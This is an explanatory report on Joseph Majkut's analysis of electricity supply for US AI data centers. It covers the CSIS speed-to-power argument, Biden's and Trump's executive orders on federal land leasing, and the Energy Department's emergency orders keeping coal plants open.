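# Joseph Majkut on federal AI infrastructure policy under Biden and Trump

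## Who is Joseph Majkut, and why does electricity matter to federal AI policy?

Joseph Majkut heads the energy and climate program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, DC. He writes about how the US government should help supply electricity to the data centers that run artificial intelligence. He trained as a climate scientist. CSIS's *Joseph Majkut* page lists degrees in mathematics from Harvey Mudd College and the Delft University of Technology and a Princeton doctorate in atmospheric and oceanic sciences. He was a congressional science fellow in the US Senate in 2014 and 2015. He came to CSIS from the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, where he directed climate policy and promoted carbon pricing, regulatory reform and low-carbon innovation. CSIS (2021) announced his appointment in September of that year.

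AI models run on large numbers of specialized chips, and their owners want the chips working around the clock. In *An Energy Strategy for National Renewal*, a chapter for the Aspen Economic Strategy Group, Majkut (2025) wrote that a large data center draws 0.1 to 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of power, and that AI companies foresaw single sites of 5 GW or more by the end of the decade. For comparison, one large nuclear reactor produces about 1 GW, and demand on the whole US grid peaked at 745 GW in 2024.

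### The March 2025 paper

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (McGeady, Majkut and colleagues, 2025) contains Majkut's fullest set of proposals. It surveys the demand for power, the plants that might meet it and the steps open to the federal government. Majkut wrote it with Cy McGeady, then a fellow in his program; Barath Harithas, then a senior fellow in the CSIS Economics Program; and Karl Smith, an economic policy consultant who specializes in AI.

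The paper acknowledges "the generous support of OpenAI" on its last page. OpenAI needs enormous computing power, and the authors cite its Stargate venture with Oracle and SoftBank, which anticipates 5 GW data centers, as an example of future demand. Faster permits, federal loan guarantees and public money for the grid would all help such a company. CSIS states that the views are the authors' own. The funding does not make them wrong, but it gives readers reason to check the central premise against research that no AI company paid for.

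McGeady and colleagues treat AI as the product of chips, data and electricity, and call electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on US computing. A binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits output, so adding more of the other inputs doesn't help. A company that already owns chips it cannot power, for example, gets no more computing by buying more. McGeady and colleagues wrote that the hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud and AI data centers, were in this position in early 2025. If they are right, a government that wants more AI computing at home has to attend to power plants and power lines before chips.

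### Speed-to-power and interconnection

The paper centers on speed-to-power, the time a proposed data center must wait before it can draw the electricity it needs. McGeady and colleagues reported waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market. They took that figure from an August 2024 Bloomberg report, and it is the long end of the range, not the typical wait.

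Developers care more about how soon they can get power than about its price, because idle chips cost them more than expensive electricity does. Majkut puts chips at roughly 80 percent of the total cost of an AI data center, the building at 15 percent and electricity at 5 percent. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore add about 5 percent to the total. Chips, however, lose value quickly. If an owner writes them off in equal parts over five years, a year without power wastes a fifth of their cost, or 16 percent of the total. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI rented portable gas generators because the grid connection would have taken too long, even though their unit cost was far higher than that of a large gas plant.

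Much of the delay comes from interconnection, the study and approval process by which a power plant or a large customer joins the grid. The utility or grid operator determines whether nearby lines and plants can handle the new connection and which upgrades must come first. A data center can wait both for its own connection and for the plants that will serve it. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge*, an earlier paper by the same four authors, gives a median wait of more than five years for new power projects in 2023. Equipment orders add to the delay. Builders can put up a gas plant in as little as a year, but turbine makers had orders stretching past 2028, so McGeady and colleagues expected a plant ordered in March 2025 to start up in 2030 at the earliest.

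Some developers can build elsewhere because a data center that trains models does not need to be near its users. Companies have taken multi-gigawatt projects of this kind to Louisiana and Mississippi, and Texas attracts them with quick grid connections and permissive rules. Other developers stay in Virginia for its fiber-optic networks and low latency, which is why the authors wanted federal policy to focus on that region.

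### How much power, and how much money

*The AI Power Surge*, the CSIS forecast, extends recent trends in capital spending, uses the falling price of chips to estimate how many that spending would buy, and assumes that each unit of computing will need less power over time. Its scenarios differ in how long the investment surge that followed ChatGPT lasts: two years, as in the dot-com boom; five years, as with the personal computer; or eight years or more, as in the Second Industrial Revolution. AI data centers drew about 4 GW in 2024. In Majkut's summary of the results, they would draw 50 GW by 2030 in the lowest case and 84 GW in the highest, which is close to the record peak demand of the main Texas grid.

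Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, had forecast in December 2024 that US data centers would need 74 to 132 GW by 2028. CSIS called its own results "roughly in line" with that range. The comparison is loose because the laboratory counted all data centers except those mining cryptocurrency, while CSIS counted only those for generative AI and looked two years further ahead.

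Majkut puts US spending on AI data centers at about $125 billion in 2024 and, if growth is high, at a cumulative total of nearly $2 trillion through 2030. The executive summary of his chapter garbles this by having spending "grow from $125 billion in 2024 to nearly $2 trillion by 2030," which reads as an annual figure sixteen times that of 2024.

CSIS thought investors could find such sums. In its top scenario, with $2.35 trillion of cumulative spending, interest and depreciation on AI data centers reach $430 billion a year in 2030, and a 42 percent gain in the productivity of American software engineers would cover that. The demand for chips also looked manageable, at 15 to 50 percent of the 2030 capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Only electricity looked like a serious obstacle. The model calculates power demand from spending, so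 its 84 GW is an estimate of what AI companies would want if investment continued, and utilities may not be able to supply it.

### Effective capacity

Why would a country with 1,318 GW of power plants struggle to find another 84? The answer in the March 2025 paper is that a plant's rated output overstates its help at the moments when the grid is under most strain. Planners count only its effective capacity, the share of rated output they can rely on when demand peaks. PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, DC, including Northern Virginia, publishes a rating for each type of plant. Dividing 1 GW of constant demand by each rating gives the amount of new plant that would cover it:

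| Type of plant | PJM rating | Plant needed for 1 GW of constant demand |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 95% | 1.05 GW |
| Coal | 84% | 1.2 GW |
| Gas | 78% | 1.3 GW |
| Onshore wind | 34% | 2.9 GW |
| Solar | 13% | 7.7 GW |

This calculation leaves out reserves and storage. Grid operators keep capacity above expected demand, and including that margin would raise every figure in the last column. Batteries that store solar power for the evening would lower the solar figure.

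McGeady and colleagues applied these ratings to the whole country, an adjustment they call rough because each region rates its plants differently. Rated capacity had grown by 172 GW since 2010, but effective capacity had stagnated and may have fallen, because wind and solar had replaced coal. The stagnation did little harm while national electricity use was flat, as it had been since about 2007. McGeady and colleagues argue that the country now has essentially no spare capacity, and that every new gigawatt of data center demand needs a new gigawatt of effective capacity in the same planning region.

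That rule is probably too strict if planners apply it to the capacity data centers request. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a June 2026 update of the Berkeley forecast, estimates that data centers use only around 50 percent of their connection capacity on average, because they build in so much backup and room for maintenance. The report notes that the generation a grid must add does not necessarily equal the connection capacity a customer requests.

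### Why the states decide

The federal government can declare AI a national priority, but it does not control most decisions about electricity. Under the Federal Power Act, states have the main authority over retail electricity rates and the plants that utilities invest in. Federal agencies regulate wholesale markets and interstate transmission, issue certain permits, hold some emergency powers, and can make loans and grants. They also manage land, which President Biden's Executive Order 14141 of January 2025 sought to open to data centers.

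McGeady and colleagues call this a "jurisdictional dilemma" but would leave the division largely unchanged. They want federal policy to give state officials better options instead of overruling them. They do not defend that choice at length, but their timetable partly explains it. Projects already under development will meet almost all the growth in demand through 2030, and private companies and state officials will make most of the investment choices. Other states would have to restructure their electricity markets to adopt the Texas system of fast connections, which McGeady and colleagues expect to be slow and politically difficult.

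They make an exception for power lines and pipelines that cross state borders. For these, they want Congress to expand the energy secretary's power to approve routes in the national interest, with federal funds to limit the cost to ratepayers, the households and businesses whose bills pay for the grid. Later, in November 2026, the Senate passed a permitting bill. Supporters say it would make data centers cover more of their electricity and grid costs, according to *America's biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries* (Edwards, 2026). The bill still needed House approval.

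### The premise in 2026

Forecasts of demand have mostly risen since the four authors wrote. Smith and colleagues at Berkeley now expect data centers to use 649 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, or 11.8 percent of US electricity, within a range of 521 to 843 TWh. (A data center drawing 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh.) *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from the electricity research institute EPRI, gives a range of 9 to 17 percent, 60 percent higher than EPRI's previous range. Rhodium Group, a research firm, projects 10 percent in its baseline and 14 percent in its high-growth case.

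Against these numbers, the top CSIS scenario looks high but possible. Running constantly, 84 GW of AI data centers would use 736 TWh, more than Berkeley's central estimate for AI and all other data center uses combined. The lower figure, 50 GW, would use 438 TWh and fits more easily. The comparison depends heavily on whether gigawatts measure average draw or connection capacity. Berkeley's 649 TWh equals an average draw of 74 GW, or 148 GW of connection capacity at 50 percent use. Majkut now seems to give this uncertainty more weight, judging by a September 2026 commentary he wrote with two co-authors, whose title presents transmission between regions as a hedge against "uncertain large loads."

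Even estimates of current data center electricity use differ widely. The Berkeley estimate by Smith and colleagues is 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent of US electricity. The Energy Institute, an industry body, puts 2025 use at nearly 313 TWh, as reported by McCarthy (2026). Growth alone is unlikely to explain a 63 percent increase in one year, so the two estimates probably count different things. A Harvard-led team identified 403 hyperscale sites in satellite images and estimated that they used 82 TWh in the year to April 2025, or 1.8 percent of the national total, as Edwards reports. Both the Berkeley and Harvard figures are modeled, not metered. Energy Central, summarizing the EPRI study, attributes 15 to 25 percent of current data center power use to AI. Applied to Berkeley's 2024 total, that share averages 3.3 to 5.5 GW, which roughly supports the 4 GW that CSIS assumed as its starting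 point.

These national shares are small, but power is short in some places. In at least four states, hyperscale sites use 10 percent or more of all electricity sold, according to Aldern (2026) in *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*. That supports the regional part of the argument. A surplus in one part of the country is of little use to a data center in another without transmission lines to carry it.

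The evidence on chips supports the premise less. Smith and colleagues base their forecast on shipments of servers and chips, and the market analysts who supply their data told them that a shortage of dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips, currently limits the market. The Berkeley researchers also revised their estimates of past electricity use slightly downward, partly because fewer AI chips had shipped in 2023 and 2024 than they had thought. Their model leaves out the availability of grid power, so their 649 TWh is roughly what the expected supply of chips would consume if every data center got a grid connection. McGeady and colleagues instead treated chips as obtainable and the power sector as the main risk to growth.

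Both shortages can exist at once. A chipmaker may sell everything it can produce while a buyer in Virginia waits years for a connection, and each company stops at whichever limit it meets first. A count of chips that owners have bought but cannot power would show which limit matters more nationally. McGeady and colleagues assert that such chips exist but do not say how many, and the Berkeley researchers assume that chips go into service. Without that count, the claim that electricity is the tightest limit is more convincing for Northern Virginia than for the United States as a whole. The case for federal help with power does not depend on that claim, because a data center with chips still cannot run them until it is connected.

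## How did Majkut read Biden's order, and what became of it?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. He told federal agencies to lease government land to companies that would build very large AI data centers there, along with enough new clean power to run them. Majkut expected the incoming administration to drop the clean-power conditions and keep much of the rest. President Trump revoked the order that July. The Energy Department has since chosen companies to build data centers on its land in Kentucky and South Carolina, and both projects will run on natural gas at first.

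### What the order required

Biden wanted sites for "frontier" data centers, meaning ones able to train AI models about as good as the best in existence. The Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) contains the order's text and its timetable:

1. By February 28, 2025, the secretaries of defense and energy would each identify at least three suitable sites, if possible. They would favor land near high-voltage lines with unused capacity.
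2. By March 31, they would invite companies to compete for leases. Applicants would have 30 days to submit plans for financing, construction, AI training, labor and security.
3. By June 30, they would announce the winners, who could then apply for leases and permits.
4. By the end of 2025, agencies would aim to issue every permit needed for construction.
5. The winners would aim to start building by January 1, 2026, and to run at full capacity by December 31, 2027.

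All these dates fell after Biden's term. The companies would own what they built and pay all costs, including market rent for the land, new transmission lines, the agencies' environmental reviews and the eventual removal of the facilities. Some lease terms did not concern energy, such as requirements that data center owners follow federal security standards and work with the government's AI Safety Institute on evaluating the risks of their models.

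The most disputed lease term required a data center's owners to have bought enough clean power to meet its needs by the time it was running. That power had to be newly built, deliverable to the site and matched to the center's use hour by hour, conditions that energy analysts call the three pillars. A contract with an old nuclear plant would not qualify because the plant is not new. A wind farm behind a congested power line would not meet the delivery condition, and a solar farm without batteries could not match the center's use at night. Gas could count as clean only if the plant captured at least 90 percent of its carbon dioxide and stored it permanently.

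### Majkut's reading on the day

Majkut discussed the order a few hours after its release on a podcast, transcribed in CSIS's *Executive Order on AI and Energy Infrastructure* (2025). He thought it had two important goals. One was to give the hyperscalers "at least an option, if not a pathway" for building the data centers that frontier AI needs. He said these companies had plenty of money but could not spend it fast enough because permits and grid connections took years.

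The other goal was to protect everyone else who buys electricity. Utilities usually spread the cost of new lines across all their customers, which works when demand grows a little everywhere, as people build houses and buy electric cars. A data center adds an enormous, constant load in one place. Majkut said the US grid had grown by about 8 percent over 20 years and would have to grow by more than 10 percent in the next five. If utilities spread those costs in the usual way, households could face steep increases to pay for equipment that mainly serves one company. He called this a potential issue, not yet a proven problem, but thought it wise to keep the costs separate.

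According to Majkut, building on federal land would let developers "skirt state and local permitting" and opposition from neighbors. Federal environmental reviews would still apply, though agencies would give these projects priority. He is only partly right about the states, because Biden's order directed the Environmental Protection Agency to work with the state and local authorities that had jurisdiction over air permits at the chosen sites. States also keep their power over retail electricity, and the project in Kentucky now needs approval from state utility regulators.

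Majkut doubted that the clean-power conditions would work commercially. Requiring new clean energy "can be a challenging economic prospect," he said, and he wanted to see whether companies could do it profitably. His later cost estimates suggest that the conditions would hurt developers more if they delayed projects than if they raised power prices, because idle chips cost a developer far more than expensive electricity does.

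In an interview for S&P Global's *Biden executive order seeks to boost AI data centers, clean power* (2025), published the same day, Majkut described federal land as a fallback. He said federal sites "could provide some optionality" if permitting proved too hard on private land. He also expected the next administration to set different conditions on energy sources.

At the end of the podcast, Majkut said the chances that the government would be carrying out the order as written a year later were "near zero," and that the clean-energy conditions were "almost certainly going to be removed." But he thought the Trump administration would probably pursue many of the order's mechanisms, because it badly wanted to beat China in AI. He saw leasing federal land as a way to start building under existing powers until Congress reformed permitting more broadly.

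The first two predictions were easy to make with six days left in Biden's term. S&P Global also noted that Trump could rescind all or part of the order. The prediction about the mechanisms was riskier, since a new president could have dropped federal leasing along with the rest of the order.

### The argument over the three pillars

In March 2025, while the order was still in force, McGeady and colleagues advised the Trump administration to rewrite it. They wanted agencies to look first for places suited to nuclear, geothermal and solar generation, and to offer those sites to the state-led nuclear hubs they also proposed. They also wanted to scrap the three pillars so that developers could use gas as part of a mix of sources.

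Biden justified the pillars by their effect on the rest of the grid. If a data center buys the whole output of an existing nuclear plant, it does run on clean power, but the plant's previous customers now need electricity from somewhere else. If gas plants supply it, total emissions rise as much as if the data center had burned the gas itself. Requiring new supply prevents that. The rules on delivery and timing stop a company from burning gas in Virginia at night and offsetting it with solar power from Texas at noon. Biden's order also cited reliability, because a grid that adds a large customer but no power plants is more likely to run short.

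McGeady and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that handing existing nuclear plants over to data centers would be like suddenly retiring those plants, and would raise prices for everyone else. They suggest approving such deals only when companies commit to building equivalent new generation. Like Biden, they want new demand matched by new capacity in the same region, but they object to the requirement that this supply be clean in every hour.

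Their stated reason is that gas offers "speed and flexibility." No other technology, they argue, adds as much effective capacity as quickly, in as many places and on such manageable financial terms. They did not expect new nuclear plants to contribute before the early 2030s, so a developer trying to open by the end of 2027 would have had to depend mostly on solar, wind and batteries. Biden's lease terms also required the clean power to have "capacity value," or effective capacity. At PJM's 13 percent rating for solar, a 5 GW data center relying on solar alone would need about 38 GW of it, more than the record 30 GW the whole country installed in 2024. Batteries would reduce the figure, and nobody was proposing to use solar alone, but the calculation shows why developers wanted other sources too. Meta's 2 GW data center in Louisiana, for instance, combines two gas plants with 1.5 GW of solar.

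The argument from speed is weaker because, according to the paper's own forecast, the turbine shortage would hold back newly ordered gas plants until at least 2030. Dropping the pillars would therefore have helped developers who already had turbines on order or who planned to open in the 2030s. It would have done little for anyone else trying to meet Biden's 2027 target, and solar is quicker to build than gas.

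The paper also doesn't estimate the extra emissions or consider a compromise. The government could have let developers run on gas for some years while they built clean replacements, or let them match clean power to their use over a year instead of every hour. Hourly matching was the hardest condition to meet quickly, and there is a good case for relaxing it, but the paper needed to argue more for having no clean-power requirement at all.

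### What Trump's order kept

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). A single sentence in it revoked Biden's order, which had lasted 190 days.

| | Biden, Order 14141 | Trump, Order 14318 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal land | At least three sites each from the Defense and Energy departments, if possible, with a date for each step | Sites from the Energy and Interior departments, and competitive leases on military bases, with no minimum number or dates |
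| Projects | Frontier AI data centers on federal sites | AI data centers above 100 megawatts (0.1 GW), and the equipment and power projects that support them, on federal or other land |
| Power | New, clean, deliverable and matched by the hour | Gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other "dispatchable baseload" sources |
| Environmental review | One broad study of common effects, with dedicated staff for each project's review | More exemptions from detailed review |
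| Money | Developers pay all costs | Federal support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase contracts |

Trump's order covers many more projects. A "qualifying project" has to meet only one of four tests: at least $500 million in committed spending, more than 100 megawatts of added demand, a national security purpose, or designation by one of four cabinet secretaries. The order defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts, so every data center project qualifies automatically. The other tests matter mainly for suppliers, such as a factory that makes transformers.

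Trump's list of power sources omits wind and solar. A data center may still use them, but a solar farm built to serve one has no clear claim to faster permits. This departs from the March advice of McGeady and colleagues, who wanted the administration to add gas to the choices on federal land while keeping solar, and to speed up permits for offshore wind near Virginia.

Trump told agencies to make more use of categorical exclusions, which exempt types of project that normally have little effect on the environment from detailed environmental review. Biden had also told agencies to apply the exclusions available to them, but Trump went further by limiting when federal funding triggers a review. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study the effects of major federal actions, and a large federal loan or grant can count as one. The Federal Register text of Trump's order creates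 a presumption that aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not give the government enough control to require a study.

Trump's offer of money was new, but he named no sum and made it depend on funds from Congress. He left out Biden's security standards, the AI Safety Institute agreements, and the rule that developers pay for the transmission lines they need. Trump's order provides for the first of the two goals Majkut had identified but not the second.

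Majkut correctly predicted that the order's mechanisms would survive. A year after the podcast, the order and its clean-power conditions were gone, but the Energy Department was using the same basic method of choosing federal sites, inviting competing proposals and negotiating long leases. Gregory Allen, the CSIS colleague who hosted the podcast, had expected the order itself to survive in revised form. Majkut said he generally agreed with Allen, but his own prediction about the mechanisms was closer to what happened.

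### The federal sites since 2025

The Energy Department began choosing sites before Trump had replaced the order. In April 2025 it listed 16 that might suit data centers, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). In July it narrowed them to four: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. It said at the time that it could select partners by the end of the year. Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025) reported that requests for proposals went out for three of the sites in September and for Paducah in November.

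**Paducah** has the most detailed plan. On July 29, 2026, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) named the investment firm Brookfield as developer and operator of a 1.8 GW data center campus. NextEra Energy will build and own 2 GW of gas generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries at or near the site. The department puts the private investment at more than $100 billion and expects construction to finish in 2031. Kentucky's Public Service Commission must still approve the power supply agreement. The site's uranium enrichment plant shut down in 2013, and ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) reports that the cleanup will continue until 2065, so the data center will open before the cleanup ends.

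The department says that Paducah's generation and storage will exceed the campus's needs, and that the surplus will lower costs for other customers. At full output, the gas plants would produce only 0.2 GW more than the campus can use. At PJM's 78 percent rating for gas, planners would count on just 1.56 GW from them when demand peaks, less than the campus needs at full capacity. Planners elsewhere may rate gas differently, and a data center rarely draws its maximum, but any promise of spare power at peak times depends heavily on the batteries, which can shift electricity from one hour to another but don't generate any.

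Parts of the three pillars also survived at Paducah without a rule. The power will be newly built and close to the data center, and gas plants can run whenever the chips do. The department announced no carbon capture, so the requirement that the power be clean is gone.

At **Savannah River**, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, chose the contractor Amentum in July 2026 to negotiate a phased lease, but Amentum did not yet have the lease. World Nuclear News describes a planned 1 GW data center with 2 GW of on-site generation, first from gas and later from advanced nuclear reactors.

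Plans for **Oak Ridge** have stalled. The department had offered two parcels there, of 95 and 150 acres, and companies submitted proposals before a December 2025 deadline. In August 2026 a department spokesman said it was turning them down for now (Pounds, *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*). The only reason he gave was that the department wanted to concentrate on Paducah and on Portsmouth, a former enrichment plant in Ohio. He did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later.

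The government had the most land to offer at the Idaho laboratory. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reports nearly 44,000 acres available for possible leasing, with selections planned by December 19, 2025. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* invited companies to propose one or more long-term leases. Developers would pay rent mostly in cash, according to Holland & Knight's *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*, and could apply separately for federal energy loans. When the department announced the Paducah project seven months after the planned selection date, it cited Portsmouth as the model and did not mention Idaho.

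Portsmouth was not among the four sites, but it moved faster than most of them. The department announced a data center project there in March 2026, four months before the one at Paducah. In late August, according to Pounds, the department was still working to complete and sign the leases at both places. Biden's timetable had called for construction to begin by the start of 2026.

McGeady and colleagues had argued that federal land would attract data centers only if it offered competitive speed-to-power. If Paducah stays on schedule, it will take about five to six years from the request for offers to the end of construction, though parts of the campus may open sooner. That is a little shorter than the longest waits in Northern Virginia, which reach seven years. Fast federal permits can do little about a turbine shortage, and a 2031 finish is consistent with McGeady and colleagues' warning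 about how long new gas plants would take.

The search for land has spread beyond the Energy Department. Biden had asked the Bureau of Land Management, which runs most of the Interior Department's public land, to find sites for clean power plants by March 2025. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump orders BLM to find public land for data centers* (2026) reported in September that the bureau had asked its state directors to identify land for the data centers themselves. The directors had already sent lists to the Interior Department's leaders, according to two people familiar with the request.

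## How did Majkut want Trump's emergency powers used, and how were they used?

President Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In February he created the National Energy Dominance Council to coordinate energy policy from the White House. In March, McGeady, Majkut and colleagues advised him to use his emergency powers mainly to speed up permits for new power plants and power lines, starting with those that could serve Northern Virginia. They saw little need for emergency orders to keep coal plants open. The Energy Department has since used such orders to keep six coal plants from retiring, none of them in PJM, the grid region that includes Northern Virginia. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled one of the first orders unlawful.

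In his declaration, Trump blamed Biden's policies for "a precariously inadequate and intermittent energy supply" and warned that new technology's demand for power would make matters worse. Few people in the industry thought this amounted to an emergency, according to S&P Global's *Datacenters drive demand uncertainty, but few see power emergency* (2025). Joe Bowring, PJM's independent market monitor, said the region had about 180 GW of capacity during a January cold snap, when demand peaked at around 145 GW. PJM never called on the 7 GW of cuts that customers had agreed to make. Bowring called supply and demand "tight," while a more worried PJM spokesman said reserves might fall short as early as 2026.

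McGeady and colleagues described a shortage that had built up over many years and would last into the 2030s. They did not debate whether the emergency was real, and they called emergency powers "a short-term solution" that had to be followed by new power generation.

### Why coal retirements matter to data centers

When a coal plant closes, its region has to replace the plant's effective capacity, the output that planners could count on at peak demand. McGeady and colleagues call this replacement "backfill." Utilities provide it before they connect new customers because their first duty is to existing customers. Suppose a region completes 2 GW of effective capacity in a year and a 1 GW coal plant closes. PJM rates coal at 84 percent, so backfill takes 0.84 GW and leaves 1.16 GW for data centers, compared with the full 2 GW if the plant stays open.

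McGeady and colleagues therefore welcomed delays to coal plant retirements, but they thought most of these delays would happen without federal orders. Utilities were already postponing closures, and high prices in PJM's capacity market, which pays plants to be available, had made old coal plants more valuable. In 2023, forecasters expected 70 to 100 GW of the country's 188 GW of coal capacity to retire by 2035. McGeady and colleagues thought such rapid closures unlikely, partly because Trump planned to repeal limits on power plants' greenhouse gas emissions, which his administration has since done.

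They therefore called emergency orders for coal "unlikely to be broadly necessary" and would have reserved the orders for exceptional cases in which "state policy forces coal plant closures that raise reliability risks." About 70 percent of the coal fleet is at least 40 years old, and they warned that running old plants harder brings forward expensive repairs. They also warned that closures utilities postpone now are likely to bunch together in the mid-2030s, when the grid will need a lot of new capacity at once.

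### The orders to keep plants open

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary require power plants to run during a war or an emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of generation. An order that may conflict with environmental rules can last 90 days, and the secretary can renew it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) lists 39 events that led to such orders between 2000 and October 1, 2026, including 23 in or after May 2025. In the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026), the numbering for that year's orders had reached 51 by mid-November.

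Many of these were ordinary uses of the power, in which grid operators asked for help during a heat wave or winter storm and the department let plants exceed their pollution limits for a few days. But the Congressional Research Service found that grid operators do not appear to have asked for the orders covering seven retiring plants, although PJM supported the order for the one in Pennsylvania, which burns gas and oil. The other six burn coal. Two are in Indiana, and Michigan, Washington, Colorado and Florida have one each.

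The administration had made keeping plants open a standing policy. In April 2025, a month after the CSIS paper, Trump signed Executive Order 14262, which told the Energy Department to identify power plants critical to reliability and to use every available legal means, including Section 202(c), to retain them. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan also called for preventing the early retirement of critical plants. In January 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the goal was "to stop the political closure of coal plants," Utility Dive reported.

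Wright's phrase resembles the exception that McGeady and colleagues allowed, but the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan, which has received the most orders, does not fit it. The state had not forced the plant to close. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had spent several years planning the closure. State regulators and the regional grid operator, MISO, approved it after finding that the replacements would more than make up for the lost generation and would meet reliability standards.

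Some evidence supported the department. POWER, a trade magazine, reports that MISO issued grid alerts on at least 40 of 69 days in the summer of 2025, and that a survey projected a regional shortfall of 1.4 GW in 2027 and 8.2 GW in 2030. But the law concerns emergencies, and a shortfall several years away is a reason to build plants instead.

The department's national study, published in July 2025, has a similar limitation. The department counted the hours per year in which demand would exceed supply, and found 8.1 on the current grid. For 2030, it found 817 hours in its low-supply case and about 270 in its high-supply case, which differ in how many existing plants retire. It cautioned that grid operators would not let demand exceed supply, so the hours represent data center growth that the grid could not serve. The study therefore mostly predicts longer waits for data centers, the problem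 McGeady and colleagues had described, rather than hundreds of hours of blackouts.

### The court ruling

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups challenged the first Campbell order. They won in the D.C. Circuit on September 11, 2026, in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). The three judges held that Section 202(c) covers a risk of substantial harm from inadequate supply that requires immediate action by the Energy Department rather than the states. They relied partly on the law's structure. The two preceding subsections encourage utilities to plan together and let states or utilities request federal help, so the judges read the emergency power as a last resort. They also noted that for almost a century, states have decided which plants to build and close.

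The ruling narrows even the exception that McGeady and colleagues proposed. The judges would allow federal action when states and utilities are "unable or unwilling to respond," which might include a state that insists on closing a plant during a shortage. But the danger would have to be immediate, so a forecast of low reserves some years ahead would not be enough.

The department has asked the full court to rehear the case. Meanwhile, it has renewed its orders for the plants in Indiana and Colorado, and on November 13 it issued a seventh order for Campbell, which runs until February 12, 2027. On November 30, the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida* (2026) announced another order, for coal-fired generation in Florida.

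### What the orders cost and what they achieved

The Environmental Defense Fund estimates that the emergency orders have cost ratepayers about $593 million, according to Planetizen's *Trump’s emergency orders to resuscitate coal plants cost ratepayers $593 million* (2026). Daly's *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* (2026) reports a Sierra Club estimate of more than $600 million, over half of it for Campbell. Both groups took part in the lawsuit, but the plant's owner, Consumers Energy, gives a similar figure for Campbell. It says it has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open, according to Walton's *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (2026). The environmental groups' figure of over $600,000 a day comes to about $320 million since the plant's planned closing date.

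For that money, ratepayers got little electricity from some of the plants. Of the six that the department kept open in 2025, two generated nothing in the first quarter of 2026 and another was offline for repairs by June, according to Howland (2026), in *How much electricity are 202(c) power plants producing?*. A plant that generates little can still be valuable as a reserve if it can start when demand peaks, which a unit under repair cannot do. Howland (2026) reported in *DOE emergency orders are incurring additional costs. What are the benefits?* that some of the units ran when the grid was under strain and may have helped.

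The backfill argument is the best case for the orders as AI policy. Campbell's owner had arranged replacements for the plant, so keeping it running as well should give its region more effective capacity than planned. But a data center needs power for decades, and a utility can't responsibly promise that based on an order that expires in 90 days. The Congressional Research Service also questions whether owners will invest in maintaining plants that run mainly under emergency orders. If a plant might break down or lose its order, it adds little to the capacity planners can offer a new customer.

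In his late-2025 chapter for the Aspen Economic Strategy Group, Majkut treated emergency orders for coal as the main climate risk from rising electricity demand. He expected US emissions to keep falling over time, because most new plants were clean and utilities still planned to retire coal. But he wrote that total emissions could rise if the government kept coal plants open and they ran more. The March paper had mainly considered reliability and speed.

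Pollution from these plants also harms people nearby. Kelly, Jagetia and Hauser (2026), in *The health harms of keeping fossil fuel plants from retiring*, attribute 33 to 59 premature deaths to the seven plants' extra operation and value the total health damage at $530 million to $901 million. All three work for the Environmental Defense Fund, and they calculated the deaths with an Environmental Protection Agency screening model, so the figures are rough estimates. If they are approximately right, the health costs are about as large as the costs on electricity bills.

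### Using emergency powers on data centers

The administration also used Section 202(c) in a way that McGeady and colleagues had not suggested. Since January 2026, it has authorized grid operators to make large customers, including data centers, switch to their own backup generators when supply runs short. In May, the Department of Energy cited the growth of data centers in one such order for PJM. Hoplamazian reports in *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders* that neither PJM nor the Southwest Power Pool, which operates from Montana to Louisiana, had used the authority by late July. PJM came close in early July, when it warned data centers to be ready to switch within 15 minutes as demand hit a record.

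This could help with speed-to-power more than the coal orders do. Planners need enough capacity to meet peak demand, so a data center that reliably leaves the grid during peaks requires less new capacity, and a utility might connect it sooner. But backup generators pollute more than grid power, and their emissions in an emergency don't count toward a site's legal limits.

### Permits and Northern Virginia

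McGeady and colleagues hoped emergency powers would mainly speed up federal permitting for all kinds of generation, and for gas pipelines and power lines. They singled out enhanced geothermal plants (which create underground reservoirs in hot rock) on federal land and offshore wind projects near Virginia. Dominion Energy, which serves Northern Virginia's data centers, planned to add 6 GW of offshore wind by 2039, as much as it planned to add in gas.

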